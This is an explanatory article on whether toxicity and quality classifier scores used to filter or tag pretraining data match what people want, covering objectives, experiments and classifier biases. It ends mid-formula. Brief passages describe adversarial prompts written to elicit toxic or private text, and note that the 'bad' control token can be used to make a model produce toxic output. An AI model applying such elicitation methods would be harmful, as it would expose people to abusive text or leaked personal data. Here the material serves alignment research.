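# Outer alignment of classifier scores used as preference signals in pretraining

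## What it means to use a classifier score as a preference signal

Pretraining is the long first stage in building a large language model. A neural network learns from a huge body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers train it to act as an assistant in later, shorter stages called post-training. Before and during pretraining, developers also run small programs that score each document, for example on how offensive or how educational it is, and they use the scores to decide what the network learns from. Whether these scores track what people want from the finished model is a question about outer alignment, a term from AI safety research.

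Without scores, pretraining is plain imitation. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the documents in the corpus, and treats them all alike. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this amounts to assuming all the data is equally good, but the quality of web text varies widely. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, private details of living people and buggy code among the things a faithful imitator will reproduce. This can happen even when the user isn't malicious. Someone who pastes in sloppy code and hopes for a clean continuation will probably get more sloppy code, because that is what usually comes next on the web.

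Developers could leave all of this to post-training, and many mostly do. Korbak and colleagues objected that it is hard to make large models forget what they have learned. Newer evidence from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) partly supports them. The study inserted short moral reflections into the pretraining text of 3-billion-parameter models. Inserting them throughout pretraining made the later assistant follow a written set of values better than adding them only near the end. But adding them late worked as well or better for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

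### Why a machine does the scoring

Pretraining datasets contain too much text for people to read. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a family of open Swiss models trained on 15 trillion tokens. One person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to read that once, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

People, or a strong language model in their place, label a small sample of the data, and a much smaller classifier learns to predict the labels and runs on everything else. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. After removing exact duplicates, the company had 97 billion web documents. It used a strong language model with a handwritten prompt to judge whether each of several hundred thousand documents was worth keeping, then trained a small quality classifier on those judgments.

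The classifier has to be small to limit the compute it uses. Minder and colleagues ran theirs over a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens in roughly 579 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). Pretraining their larger model on 500 billion tokens took about 6,300 GPU-hours. They also had a mid-sized language model write reflections of about fifty tokens each on a tenth of the documents, which took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as the pretraining run.

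### Scorers, and what developers do with a score

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to call a text rude, disrespectful or otherwise harmful. The usual definition comes from moderating online comments, where a toxic comment is one "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a free classifier trained on labelled comments. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, also trained on comments. Both teams applied these classifiers to web documents in general, which are a different kind of text.

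A quality classifier scores how much a document resembles a chosen reference set, such as Wikipedia, or how well it meets a written standard, such as educational value. Filtering by these scores does not necessarily remove harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept 93.5% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. Random deletion would have kept only 85% of them, so the classifier removed harmful sentences less often than other sentences. A second classifier, trained on a broader sample of web pages, removed 45% of sentences and kept 69.3% of the harmful ones, compared with the 55% expected by chance.

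People or an AI judge say which of two texts they prefer, and a reward model learns to give the preferred text a higher score. Developers built reward models to grade an assistant's answers, and scoring training documents in a similar way is newer. In *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared pairs of documents from small post-training datasets and picked the one more useful for training. Each document was compared seven times, and a standard statistical model turned its wins and losses into a single score. Terms are used loosely in this literature, and Korbak and colleagues call any scorer a reward function, including a program that counts breaches of a Python style guide.

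The bluntest way to use a score is filtering, which means training only on documents whose score passes a threshold. The retention fraction, k, is the share of the original text that remains. *Dolma* compares a lenient toxicity threshold, which removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, with a very strict one, which removed 29.1–34.9% and generally gave better benchmark results.

In conditional training, the developer puts a control token before each segment to mark its score as good or bad, trains the model on all the segments, and later has it generate text after the good token. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 on models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, though the same classifier both tagged the training data and graded the output. Cui and colleagues now do something similar at 7.5 billion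 parameters and above, with five labels running from low to high quality. When they trained a model from scratch and labelled only its mathematics and code documents, its average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

A developer can also give high-scoring text more weight. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers, discarded the bottom eleven, and repeated the best of the remaining nine up to about twice. By its measurements, this schedule was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling evenly from the tiers it kept.

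For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues both dropped and reweighted documents. To filter for toxicity, they used texts from *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) that had been rated for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias and violence. Positive examples were scarce, so they counted any text with a total score above zero as toxic. For each of nine languages, they trained a two-layer network on top of an existing multilingual encoder, scored the web documents, and dropped the 5% with the highest scores. Separate quality filters kept the best 33% of documents in the larger languages and, late in training, the best 10%. In the last stage, they sampled the better-scoring code twice.

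The 5% is a quota, so if only 1% of the web pages in some language are toxic, at least four fifths of the pages the filter removes there are not toxic. The team also did not apply the toxicity filter to its education-filtered English data, because it judged that filtering by education score had already removed the toxic pages. That may well be true of an education prompt, but the Wikipedia result above is a reason to check.

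### Outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment. The base objective is the criterion that training optimises, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between it and what the programmers intended. The inner alignment problem arises when the trained network pursues a goal of its own that differs from the base objective, even though the two agree on the training data. In the paper's toy example, the base objective is to reach the door, as intended, but every door in the training mazes is red. The agent may learn to pursue red objects instead, and head for them in a new maze where the doors are blue.

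*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) later gave a stricter definition. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if it would do nothing people would judge to be bad when pursuing, without mistakes, the goal its behaviour reveals. The objective of maximising paperclips fails this test however well the training goes. Some researchers doubt that separating outer from inner alignment helps. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) cites Alex Turner's argument that trying to capture what we want in a loss function adds unnecessary difficulty.

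For pretraining, Hubinger's idealisation is fairly easy to picture. A model that predicts a filtered corpus perfectly reproduces the text that passed the filter, with its opinions, its tone and its gaps. Outer alignment then asks whether people would want a perfect imitator of the text that passed. (With conditional training, it would be an imitator of the text tagged as good.)

Whether the objective is right is a separate question from whether the classifier is accurate. A classifier could agree with its human labellers on every document, and the objective could still be wrong because the labellers had answered the wrong question. Conversely, an inaccurate classifier does not always make the objective wrong. Minder and colleagues had a stronger language model re-check 975 documents that their safety classifier had put in its most severe class. It confirmed that rating for 2.7% and judged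 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code. This precision is very low, but false alarms did little harm in their main method, which kept flagged documents in the corpus and added a reflection to each. In the filtered model they trained for comparison, a false alarm removed the document from what the model learned to predict.

### From preference to behaviour

Three links connect what people want with what the trained model does.

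- From wants to labels: someone turns a wish about the model into a question about a text, and raters or an AI judge answer it.
- From labels to scores: a classifier learns to predict those answers and runs on text that nobody labelled.
- From scores to behaviour: developers drop, tag or reweight documents, and a network trained on the result behaves in some way.

Suppose a man posts on a sexual-health forum that it has burned when he pees since a one-night stand. He uses crude words for sex and body parts, and explains which test the clinic ran and what cleared up the infection. The post is useful, and people in the same position will ask a chatbot about the problem in similar words. Now suppose a developer filters pretraining data with Detoxify.

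The labels would probably be fine, because a rater asked whether this post would drive people out of a discussion on a health forum would most likely say no. The failure occurs between the labels and the scores. Detoxify's model card, *unbiased toxic roberta*, warns that text with swearing is likely to count as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7% toxic. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, adds that the problem remains even in the version trained to reduce bias. So the post gets a high toxicity score, and the filter drops it.

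This error falls systematically on posts that discuss sex the way people do outside a clinic. Repeated a million times, it leaves the base model with less of that talk to learn from, though a single lost post would make no difference. Corpus builders have had similar concerns. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that its adult filter uses only web addresses, partly because lists of banned words had removed legal and medical text from an earlier corpus. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) separates toxic text from "topical" text, which discusses or teaches about a harmful subject, and concludes that current curation does not adequately distinguish the two.

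Small changes to the example break a different link. If the raters had marked the post as toxic because of its vocabulary, the classifier would have copied their mistake and still scored high on accuracy. The failure would then be between wants and labels. If the post really was abuse, and was labelled and scored correctly, dropping it could still backfire. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) summarises work finding that toxicity filtering also weakens a model's ability to recognise toxic text. That failure is between scores and behaviour, and it may be the hardest to foresee. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that classifier-based filtering is hard to get right when developers care more about how a model behaves than about what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)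 likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, though it still calls the approach promising.

### When a quality score is a preference signal

The score is a proxy that developers can measure, and the target is a model that behaves well and is useful. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. A toxicity score is clearly meant as a proxy for what people want, since Korbak and colleagues introduce theirs as an estimate of human preference judgements. Quality scores are less clearly meant this way. Cui and colleagues describe Korbak's tags as aimed at alignment and their own as aimed at capabilities.

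A reasonable test of whether a classifier score is a preference signal is to ask why the developer would replace the classifier. If they would replace it because careful readers disagree with its ratings, the score is a preference signal. If they would replace it because another classifier gives better benchmark results or lower prediction error, whatever readers think of the new classifier's selections, the score is only a predictor of those results.

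Reflection AI did both. It checked its classifiers against judgements of quality, including a hand-picked set with tricky cases such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. But its primary test was to train models on the differently sorted data and compare their compute efficiency, because agreement with human judgement "does not necessarily predict" it. The two tests put the classifiers in the same order. If they had disagreed, Reflection AI would presumably have gone with the efficiency result, so the score is mainly a predictor of efficiency. Showing that readers dislike some of the score's choices would then be a weak objection. It would be better to ask whether the efficiency measurements capture what people want from a model.

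## How scores enter the training objective

A score can affect a model only through the training objective, the quantity that training maximizes. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that use a score. Hubinger's strict definition of outer alignment concerns what a perfect learner would generate, which is fairly easy to work out from the formulas for most of these objectives.

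### The objectives and what a perfect learner would do

Let $x$ be a document with segments $x^1, x^2, \dots$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. The corpus is a distribution $p$ over documents, and $\pi$ is the model's distribution. A scorer $R$ gives each segment a number, and higher numbers mean better text. For toxicity, $R$ is minus the classifier's estimated probability that the sentence is toxic, so it ranges from −1 to 0.

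Ordinary pretraining uses maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x)=\log \pi(x)$$

Training adds this up over the corpus. Probabilities have to sum to one, so a model can't raise one document without lowering others, and the best possible total comes from copying the corpus exactly, $\pi = p$. If each document also carries a weight $w(x)$ of zero or more, the best the model can do is copy the weighted corpus:

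$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

Filtering is maximum likelihood with a weight of one for documents whose average score beats a threshold $t$, and zero for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log \pi(x) & \text{if } \operatorname{avg}R(x)>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A perfect learner therefore samples from the original distribution truncated at the threshold, with probability $p(x)/k$ for documents that pass and zero for the others. If the retention fraction $k$ is a quarter, each surviving document becomes four times as probable, and the relative probabilities of the survivors don't change. Because the filter uses a document's average score, a long, otherwise clean article can pass with an abusive sentence in it, and the perfect learner would reproduce that sentence.

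For conditional training, let $c^i$ be the control token before segment $x^i$, *good* if $R(x^i)\ge t$ and *bad* otherwise. The model learns text and tokens together by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x)=\log \pi(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots)$$

Suppose the developer inserts *good* before the next segment. A perfect learner would write segment $x^i$, given the earlier text $x^{<i}$, with probability

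$$\pi^*(x^i\mid x^{<i},\text{good})=\frac{p(x^i\mid x^{<i})}{P(\text{good}\mid x^{<i})}\quad\text{if } R(x^i)\ge t,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This makes the same kind of cut as filtering, one segment at a time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes it as Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a text given *good* is proportional to how common the text is, times the probability of *good* given the text.

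Conditional training on individually scored segments has a different effect from deleting every document that contains a bad sentence. For example, a corpus might consist of two-sentence documents, half of which open with a harmless remark about gardening and half with one about immigration. Suppose the second sentence is good nine times in ten after the gardening remark, but only one time in ten after the immigration remark. If a filter drops every document with a bad sentence, 90% of the remaining documents are about gardening. Conditional training keeps the topics at half each, because both openings are good, and the model continues the immigration remark with one of the rare good sentences. If people want a model that can discuss immigration, conditional training seems clearly better.

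In practice, when Korbak and colleagues sampled text for two of their three tasks, toxicity and personal information, they put *good* only at the start and blocked both tokens after that. During training, they had left a random 1% of sentences untagged. A perfect learner would treat the missing tokens as more of these omissions and return to ordinary web text after one good sentence. The low scores they measured probably arose partly because clean openings lead to clean continuations, and partly because the network carried the token's influence further than a perfect learner would.

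Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments and pushes down each token $x^i_j$ of the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{R(x^i)>t}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{R(x^i)\le t}\sum_j\log\bigl(1-\pi(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\bigr)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has no simple formula, and it is odd in at least one case. When a partial sentence has only low-scoring continuations in the corpus, the objective penalizes every continuation that people wrote, so a perfect learner would put its probability on words that nobody wrote there.

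Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text and weights each segment by its exponentiated score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_i \log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})\,\exp\bigl(R(x^i)/\beta\bigr)$$

Under the weighting rule above, a perfect learner samples from the original distribution multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that a common form of reinforcement learning has an optimum of the same form.) The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly the learner favors high scores. For toxicity the team settled on $\beta=1$, which gives a very weak preference. A sentence with the worst possible score still has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, compared with 1 for the cleanest. Even a perfect learner could therefore lower the expected toxicity score of its next sentence by at most 63%.

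Advantage-weighted regression replaces $R$ in the exponent with $R-V$, where $V$ is a running prediction of the segment's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_i\sum_j \log\pi(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x^i)-V(x^i_j)}{\beta}\right)-(1-\alpha)\sum_i\sum_j\bigl(V(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\bigr)^2$$

The second term trains the prediction $V$, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. A segment now gets extra weight when it scores higher than predicted. If $V$ depends only on the text before each token, it scales the weight of every candidate for that token by the same factor and cancels out, so a perfect learner learns the same distribution as it would under reward weighting.

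All of these optima depend only on the corpus and the score. Where $R$ is wrong about a text, a perfect learner reproduces the mistake, and a bigger model or a longer training run only brings the result closer to that. For example, filtering removes the sexual-health post from the previous section, while conditional training keeps it in the corpus but teaches the model to write it after *bad*.

The personal-information task in the same study is an even clearer case. Its scorer, a program called Scrubadub, searched for patterns such as phone numbers and used a recogniser to find the names of people, places and organisations. A sentence counted as good only if the program found none of these. A perfect learner writing after *good* would never give out a stranger's phone number, but if the recogniser worked well, it would also never mention public names such as Napoleon or Paris.

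### The 2023 experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Apertus used about 4,500 times as many. The models had 124 million parameters and the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2. For the toxicity and personal information experiments, they were trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open corpus. For the Python style experiments, they were trained on 1.5 million files from GitHub, scored by the style-guide checker. To grade a model, the team drew 4,096 short samples from it without a prompt and averaged their scores.

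Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the most toxic samples improved by about as much. It got the best score on every task except Python style, where filtering did better. Scores for both methods were still falling when the training data ran out. The two weighted methods improved scores only slightly, which for toxicity is roughly what one would expect with the gentle $\beta$.

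Filtering reduced some capabilities. The filter kept about the best-scoring quarter of the documents, so the model went through the same text about four times. The team estimated general ability by how far each model's distribution was from that of GPT-3 (or, for code, a related model). On personal information and Python style, filtering produced a larger distance than any other method. This measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, as the team acknowledged, and filtering compared better on other measures. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests given after extra training on each task, the toxicity-filtered model averaged 71.0, compared with 71.4 for the conditionally trained model and 72.1 for the ordinary one. For Python, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining at solving programming problems within a hundred attempts.

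Reward weighting did much worse on GLUE for the toxicity task, scoring 58.2, compared with 53.4 for a network with no pretraining. The settings may explain this better than the method does. For that task, the team chose a batch size of 1,024 for the two weighted methods and 64 for the rest, so the weighted methods made about a sixteenth as many updates on the same data. On the personal information task, with a batch size of 64 and a different $\beta$, reward weighting scored 70.1.

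The team also attacked its models with prompts that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote to draw out bad text. The most effective prompts became examples for the next round. After ten rounds on toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models' average scores were up to ten times better than those of ordinary models. On toxicity, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average score of 0.96, while the most effective one against the conditionally trained model drew replies averaging 0.16. Unlikelihood training did best on toxicity and worst on personal information.

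Some cases were much worse than the averages suggest, though. On personal information, the conditionally trained model's worst prompt, a list of placeholder email addresses, drew 0.058 detections per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. Under every objective, scores kept getting worse from round to round with no sign of levelling off. The perfect-learner analysis doesn't help much here, because the training data almost never contains an insult straight after *good*, so the objective hardly constrains what should follow it.

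Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing the scores later in pretraining. They trained models normally for half or nine tenths of pretraining, then used the scores for the remaining tokens. On personal information, conditional training had an average score of 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when started halfway, and 0.0023 when used only for the last 330 million tokens. The model trained with the scores throughout also took ten rounds of attack to become as leaky as a late-trained one was after one round.

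This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback's timing, because the late-trained models saw fewer scored tokens. Adding two new tokens to a half-trained model also set it back for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter budget. The team left out reinforcement learning, already a standard way to use feedback, because its own attempts had not produced competitive results.

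### One scorer in every role

In the toxicity experiment, the team used Detoxify's scores to tag the training data, grade the finished models, and decide which attack prompts went on to the next round. They also chose thresholds and other settings partly by these scores.

The drop in the toxicity score shows that a pretrained model can follow a score closely, but it is much weaker evidence that people would find the model's output less offensive. Given how Detoxify treats swearing, a model that had learned only to avoid swear words might well have achieved much of the same improvement. Testing whether the output is less offensive would require human raters, or at least a scorer with different faults. The circularity matters less for Python style, where the aim is almost entirely to pass the style checker.

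The threshold adds to the problem. The researchers have said that they chose a cautious threshold for conditional training, so that *good* marked only about the safest 5% of sentences and *bad* marked the other 95%. The published toxicity threshold is a score of 0.00056, so a sentence with an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic counted as bad, and most of the text marked *bad* was harmless. The distinction the models were trained on was therefore closer to "extremely bland" against "everything else" than to polite against abusive. The conditionally trained models' samples were in fact less varied than those of ordinary models. Their average score of 0.0011 was also about twice the threshold, so even by the classifier's measure they were some way from learning the distinction perfectly.

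The researchers found that their models tended to write toxic text after the *bad* token, even though a lot of harmless text had also been labeled with it. Someone could therefore use the token to make a conditionally trained model produce toxic text. One suggestion in the discussion of the work was to delete the token before releasing the model, which would make this behavior harder to find but wouldn't remove what the model had learned.

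### Whether pretraining has to be outer misaligned

The researchers concluded from these results that pretraining need not be outer misaligned, and that the problem comes from the maximum likelihood objective. A model that imitates its data behaves well only when good behaviour is also the most likely continuation of the prompt. This is not the case when the prompt contains sloppy code, which tends to be followed by more sloppy code, or a stated opinion, which is usually followed by agreement. Some of these failures get worse as the imitation gets better. A score lets training separate the examples worth copying from the rest, and the researchers conjectured that a rich enough reward model could teach a network to leave out whatever people dislike in its data.

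Nearly everything depends on the "rich enough" condition, as they conceded. They wrote that rule-based scorers and classifiers trained on human judgements are both limited, and that a model can exploit them, for example where the human raters didn't know enough to spot a mistake. They hoped that better ways of building reward models would carry over to pretraining. Korbak is more pessimistic in his thesis, writing that "we will never be certain if we have the right reward function". He also notes that a single number may be too crude to express what different people want. In two studies he cites, raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

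Korbak's answer is to stay close to human text. He argues that web text contains a lot of implicit information about human preferences, and that staying close to it should keep a model's behaviour understandable. The optima for filtering, conditional training and reward weighting all have $p$ as a factor, so a perfect learner never writes text that has zero probability under $p$. This is a reasonable defence against a score that is badly wrong on strange text, but it doesn't help with the health post or Napoleon, where the score is wrong about ordinary text.

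By Hubinger's definition, the claim is true if $R$ is good enough. Replacing maximum likelihood removes one source of outer misalignment, the assumption that all text is equally worth copying, but makes outer alignment depend on the scorer.

### Control tokens since 2023

At about the same time, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) described a similar approach, which attaches toxicity scores to pretraining text as raw numbers or as plain-language instructions. For comparison, the researchers also trained on text filtered to remove samples that scored above 0.5 on Perspective API, a public toxicity-scoring service. The filter removed about 4% of the data. Scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable, but a label that applies to 4% of the text clearly means something different from one that applies to 95%.

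Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2 later that year, on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues described the results as good. According to *Dolma*, Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not give the threshold, the unit of text it scored, or enough detail about the tokens to reproduce the method.

More recent work has moved to larger models, and some of it avoids the circular grading. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched the benchmark average of one trained normally on half as much data again. When the researchers put Wikipedia's address in front of the model's output, its toxicity score on Detoxify was several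 times lower than that of a normally trained model without an address. Detoxify had played no part in choosing the tags, so the model can't simply have learned that classifier's quirks from them. The grading still has Detoxify's usual faults, of course, and Wikipedia articles contain very little swearing. (Another 2025 project, Safety Pretraining, attached tags to harmful text as one of several measures.)

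Cui and colleagues tested their models on mathematics questions and programming tests. Their labels came from a language model that rated each document's writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. In one experiment, they took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and continued its pretraining on labelled mathematics or labelled code. They then put each of the five labels in front of the test questions.

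| Label at test time | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| No label | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

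For mathematics, the labels roughly matched their intended meaning, and prompting with a low-quality label made results substantially worse. For code, the top label gave the worst results of the five on both tests. Only about 3.5% of the code had received that label, and it tended to be templated and stylistically narrow. When prompted with the top label, the model also more often imported software libraries that the test environment didn't have. Cui and colleagues think that their rubric "likely conflates conventionality with quality". If they had graded the generated code with the same judge that labelled the training data, the top label would presumably have looked best and they would have missed the problem.

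Every label still beat ordinary training on code, but the researchers could not rely on a label's name to identify good documents. For their main results, they used whichever label worked best on each benchmark, and made the same choice for the ordinary model. In effect, the rater sorted the documents into groups, and the researchers used benchmark results to determine which group was good.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, labelled each stretch of roughly 256 tokens with the features it contained, out of a list of 844, instead of rating it as good or bad. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate pieces, some of which people can interpret. Their 3-billion-parameter model takes in the labels through a channel that the text cannot alter, and users choose which features to turn up or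 down. They chose this design partly because a developer who trains with a few hand-picked labels and later needs a different one has to restart pretraining.

Steering through this channel was hard to undo. When an automated attacker added text to the prompt to cancel the steering, 92% of the effect remained, as rated by a separate language model, compared with 26% for a comparable open model steered by an ordinary prompt. But producing so many labels takes a lot of compute. Korbak and colleagues had expected scoring to need little compute relative to pretraining, because a scorer can be much smaller than the model. Castillo and colleagues reused 54 billion labelled tokens for nearly ten passes, and estimate that labelling enough fresh text for the whole run would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining.

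The gap between a label and its effect also remained when the labels no longer expressed a preference. Each feature has a short written description, so one can steer by picking the features whose descriptions resemble the request. Settings chosen this way had a similarity of only 0.03 to settings derived from example texts, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41.

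## What quality classifiers measure

Most quality classifiers either compare documents with a reference set or predict a language model's ratings. Developers call the score "quality" in both cases, though it depends heavily on the reference set or rating prompt they chose.

### Classifiers built from a reference set

OpenAI trained its filter for GPT-3 to distinguish a reference set from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The filter is a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a document. It converts the total into the document's score, which is the estimated probability that the document came from the reference set. The only human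 judgement was which collections to count as good, since nobody rated individual documents.

The filter had no fixed threshold. For each document, it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number exceeded one minus the score. With OpenAI's setting, a document with score $s$ has a $(2-s)^{-9}$ chance of survival. That is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for zero, so a few atypical documents always get through. In *The Pile* (2021), the same rule with a similar classifier kept about 6% of Common Crawl text. (Filtering too aggressively this way can make a model worse, as *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found.)

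The classifier used to filter DCLM, a widely used open corpus, follows the same plan with an unusual reference set. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that half of the classifier's 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions with answers. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its top-scoring answer and dropped questions whose best answer scored below five. They used 200,000 ordinary web pages as negatives and trained fastText, a small classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They then kept the top-scoring 10% of the pool.

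The choice of reference set made a large difference. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and averaged their results on 22 benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scores zero. The average was 41.0 with the instructions and Reddit answers as the reference set, 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia. A model trained with the same settings but no classifier scored 38.3. Filtering for pages like Wikipedia's therefore seems to have been worse than using no classifier, although most people would probably say Wikipedia is better written than Reddit.

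### Classifiers that predict a language model's ratings

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the best-known classifier of this type, FineWeb-Edu. The team asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points for separate criteria. The prompt focused on primary and middle-school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A page can therefore score low without being badly written or wrong.

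An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The team fitted a linear regression to predict Llama's ratings from those numbers, training on 410,000 ratings and testing on another 50,000. Running this classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours. Pages whose predicted rating rounded to 3 or more went into the final corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

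On the held-back pages, the classifier's accept-or-reject decisions had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher with the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the classifier accepted. Because it treats Llama's ratings as correct, the score doesn't measure Llama's own mistakes. The team chose the threshold of 3 by trying several and picking the one that best balanced results on knowledge benchmarks with results on other tests.

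Filtering raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter also raised the share of pages on teaching, history, culture and politics, and lowered the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on the filtered text was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and worse at predicting Reddit and the web in general.

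Neither DCLM's classifier nor FineWeb-Edu's agrees very well with other judgements of quality. Reflection AI tested both on a hand-picked set of tricky pages. Given one good page and one bad one, DCLM's classifier scored the good page higher 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures were still only 60% and 66% on a natural sample of web pages, which should be easier, with Reflection AI's language-model judge deciding which pages were worth keeping. Some disagreement is to be expected from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, because it looks for something narrower than quality.

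### What an ideal reference-set classifier would rank by

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that resemblance to the reference set is only half of what a reference-set score measures, even if the classifier is perfect. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes DCLM's score as a measure of resemblance, which is a natural reading.

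Let $p_H(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ in the high-quality reference set and $p_L(x)$ its probability in ordinary web text. The developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of documents from each. If you draw one training document at random, the chance that it is $x$ and comes from the reference set is $\tfrac12 p_H(x)$. The chance that it is $x$ and comes from the web is $\tfrac12 p_L(x)$. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives $x$ the score

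$$s(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x)+p_L(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_L(x)}$$

The density ratio $r$ is how much more probable the document is in the reference set than on the web. The score always rises with $r$, so ranking documents by score gives the same order as ranking them by $r$. Unequal numbers of examples would change the scores but not the order. A document can rank high because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

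For example, suppose film reviews make up 12% of the reference set and 15% of the web, while simple explanations of scientific facts make up 3% of the reference set and 0.3% of the web. Assume for simplicity that the reviews in the reference set are like those on the web, and that the same is true of the explanations. Document A is a film review, and document B explains why ice floats.

| | Share of reference set | Share of web | Density ratio | Score |
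|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: film review | 12% | 15% | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| B: why ice floats | 3% | 0.3% | 10 | 0.91 |

The reference set contains four times as many film reviews as explanations, so a score that measured only how typical a document is of that set would be higher for A. The classifier gives B the higher score because the web has few pages like it. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove every film review, even though the developer included many of them as examples of good text.

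The same result follows from the formula for a filtered corpus. If the filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the web, namely the documents whose density ratio is at least $\tau$, their distribution is

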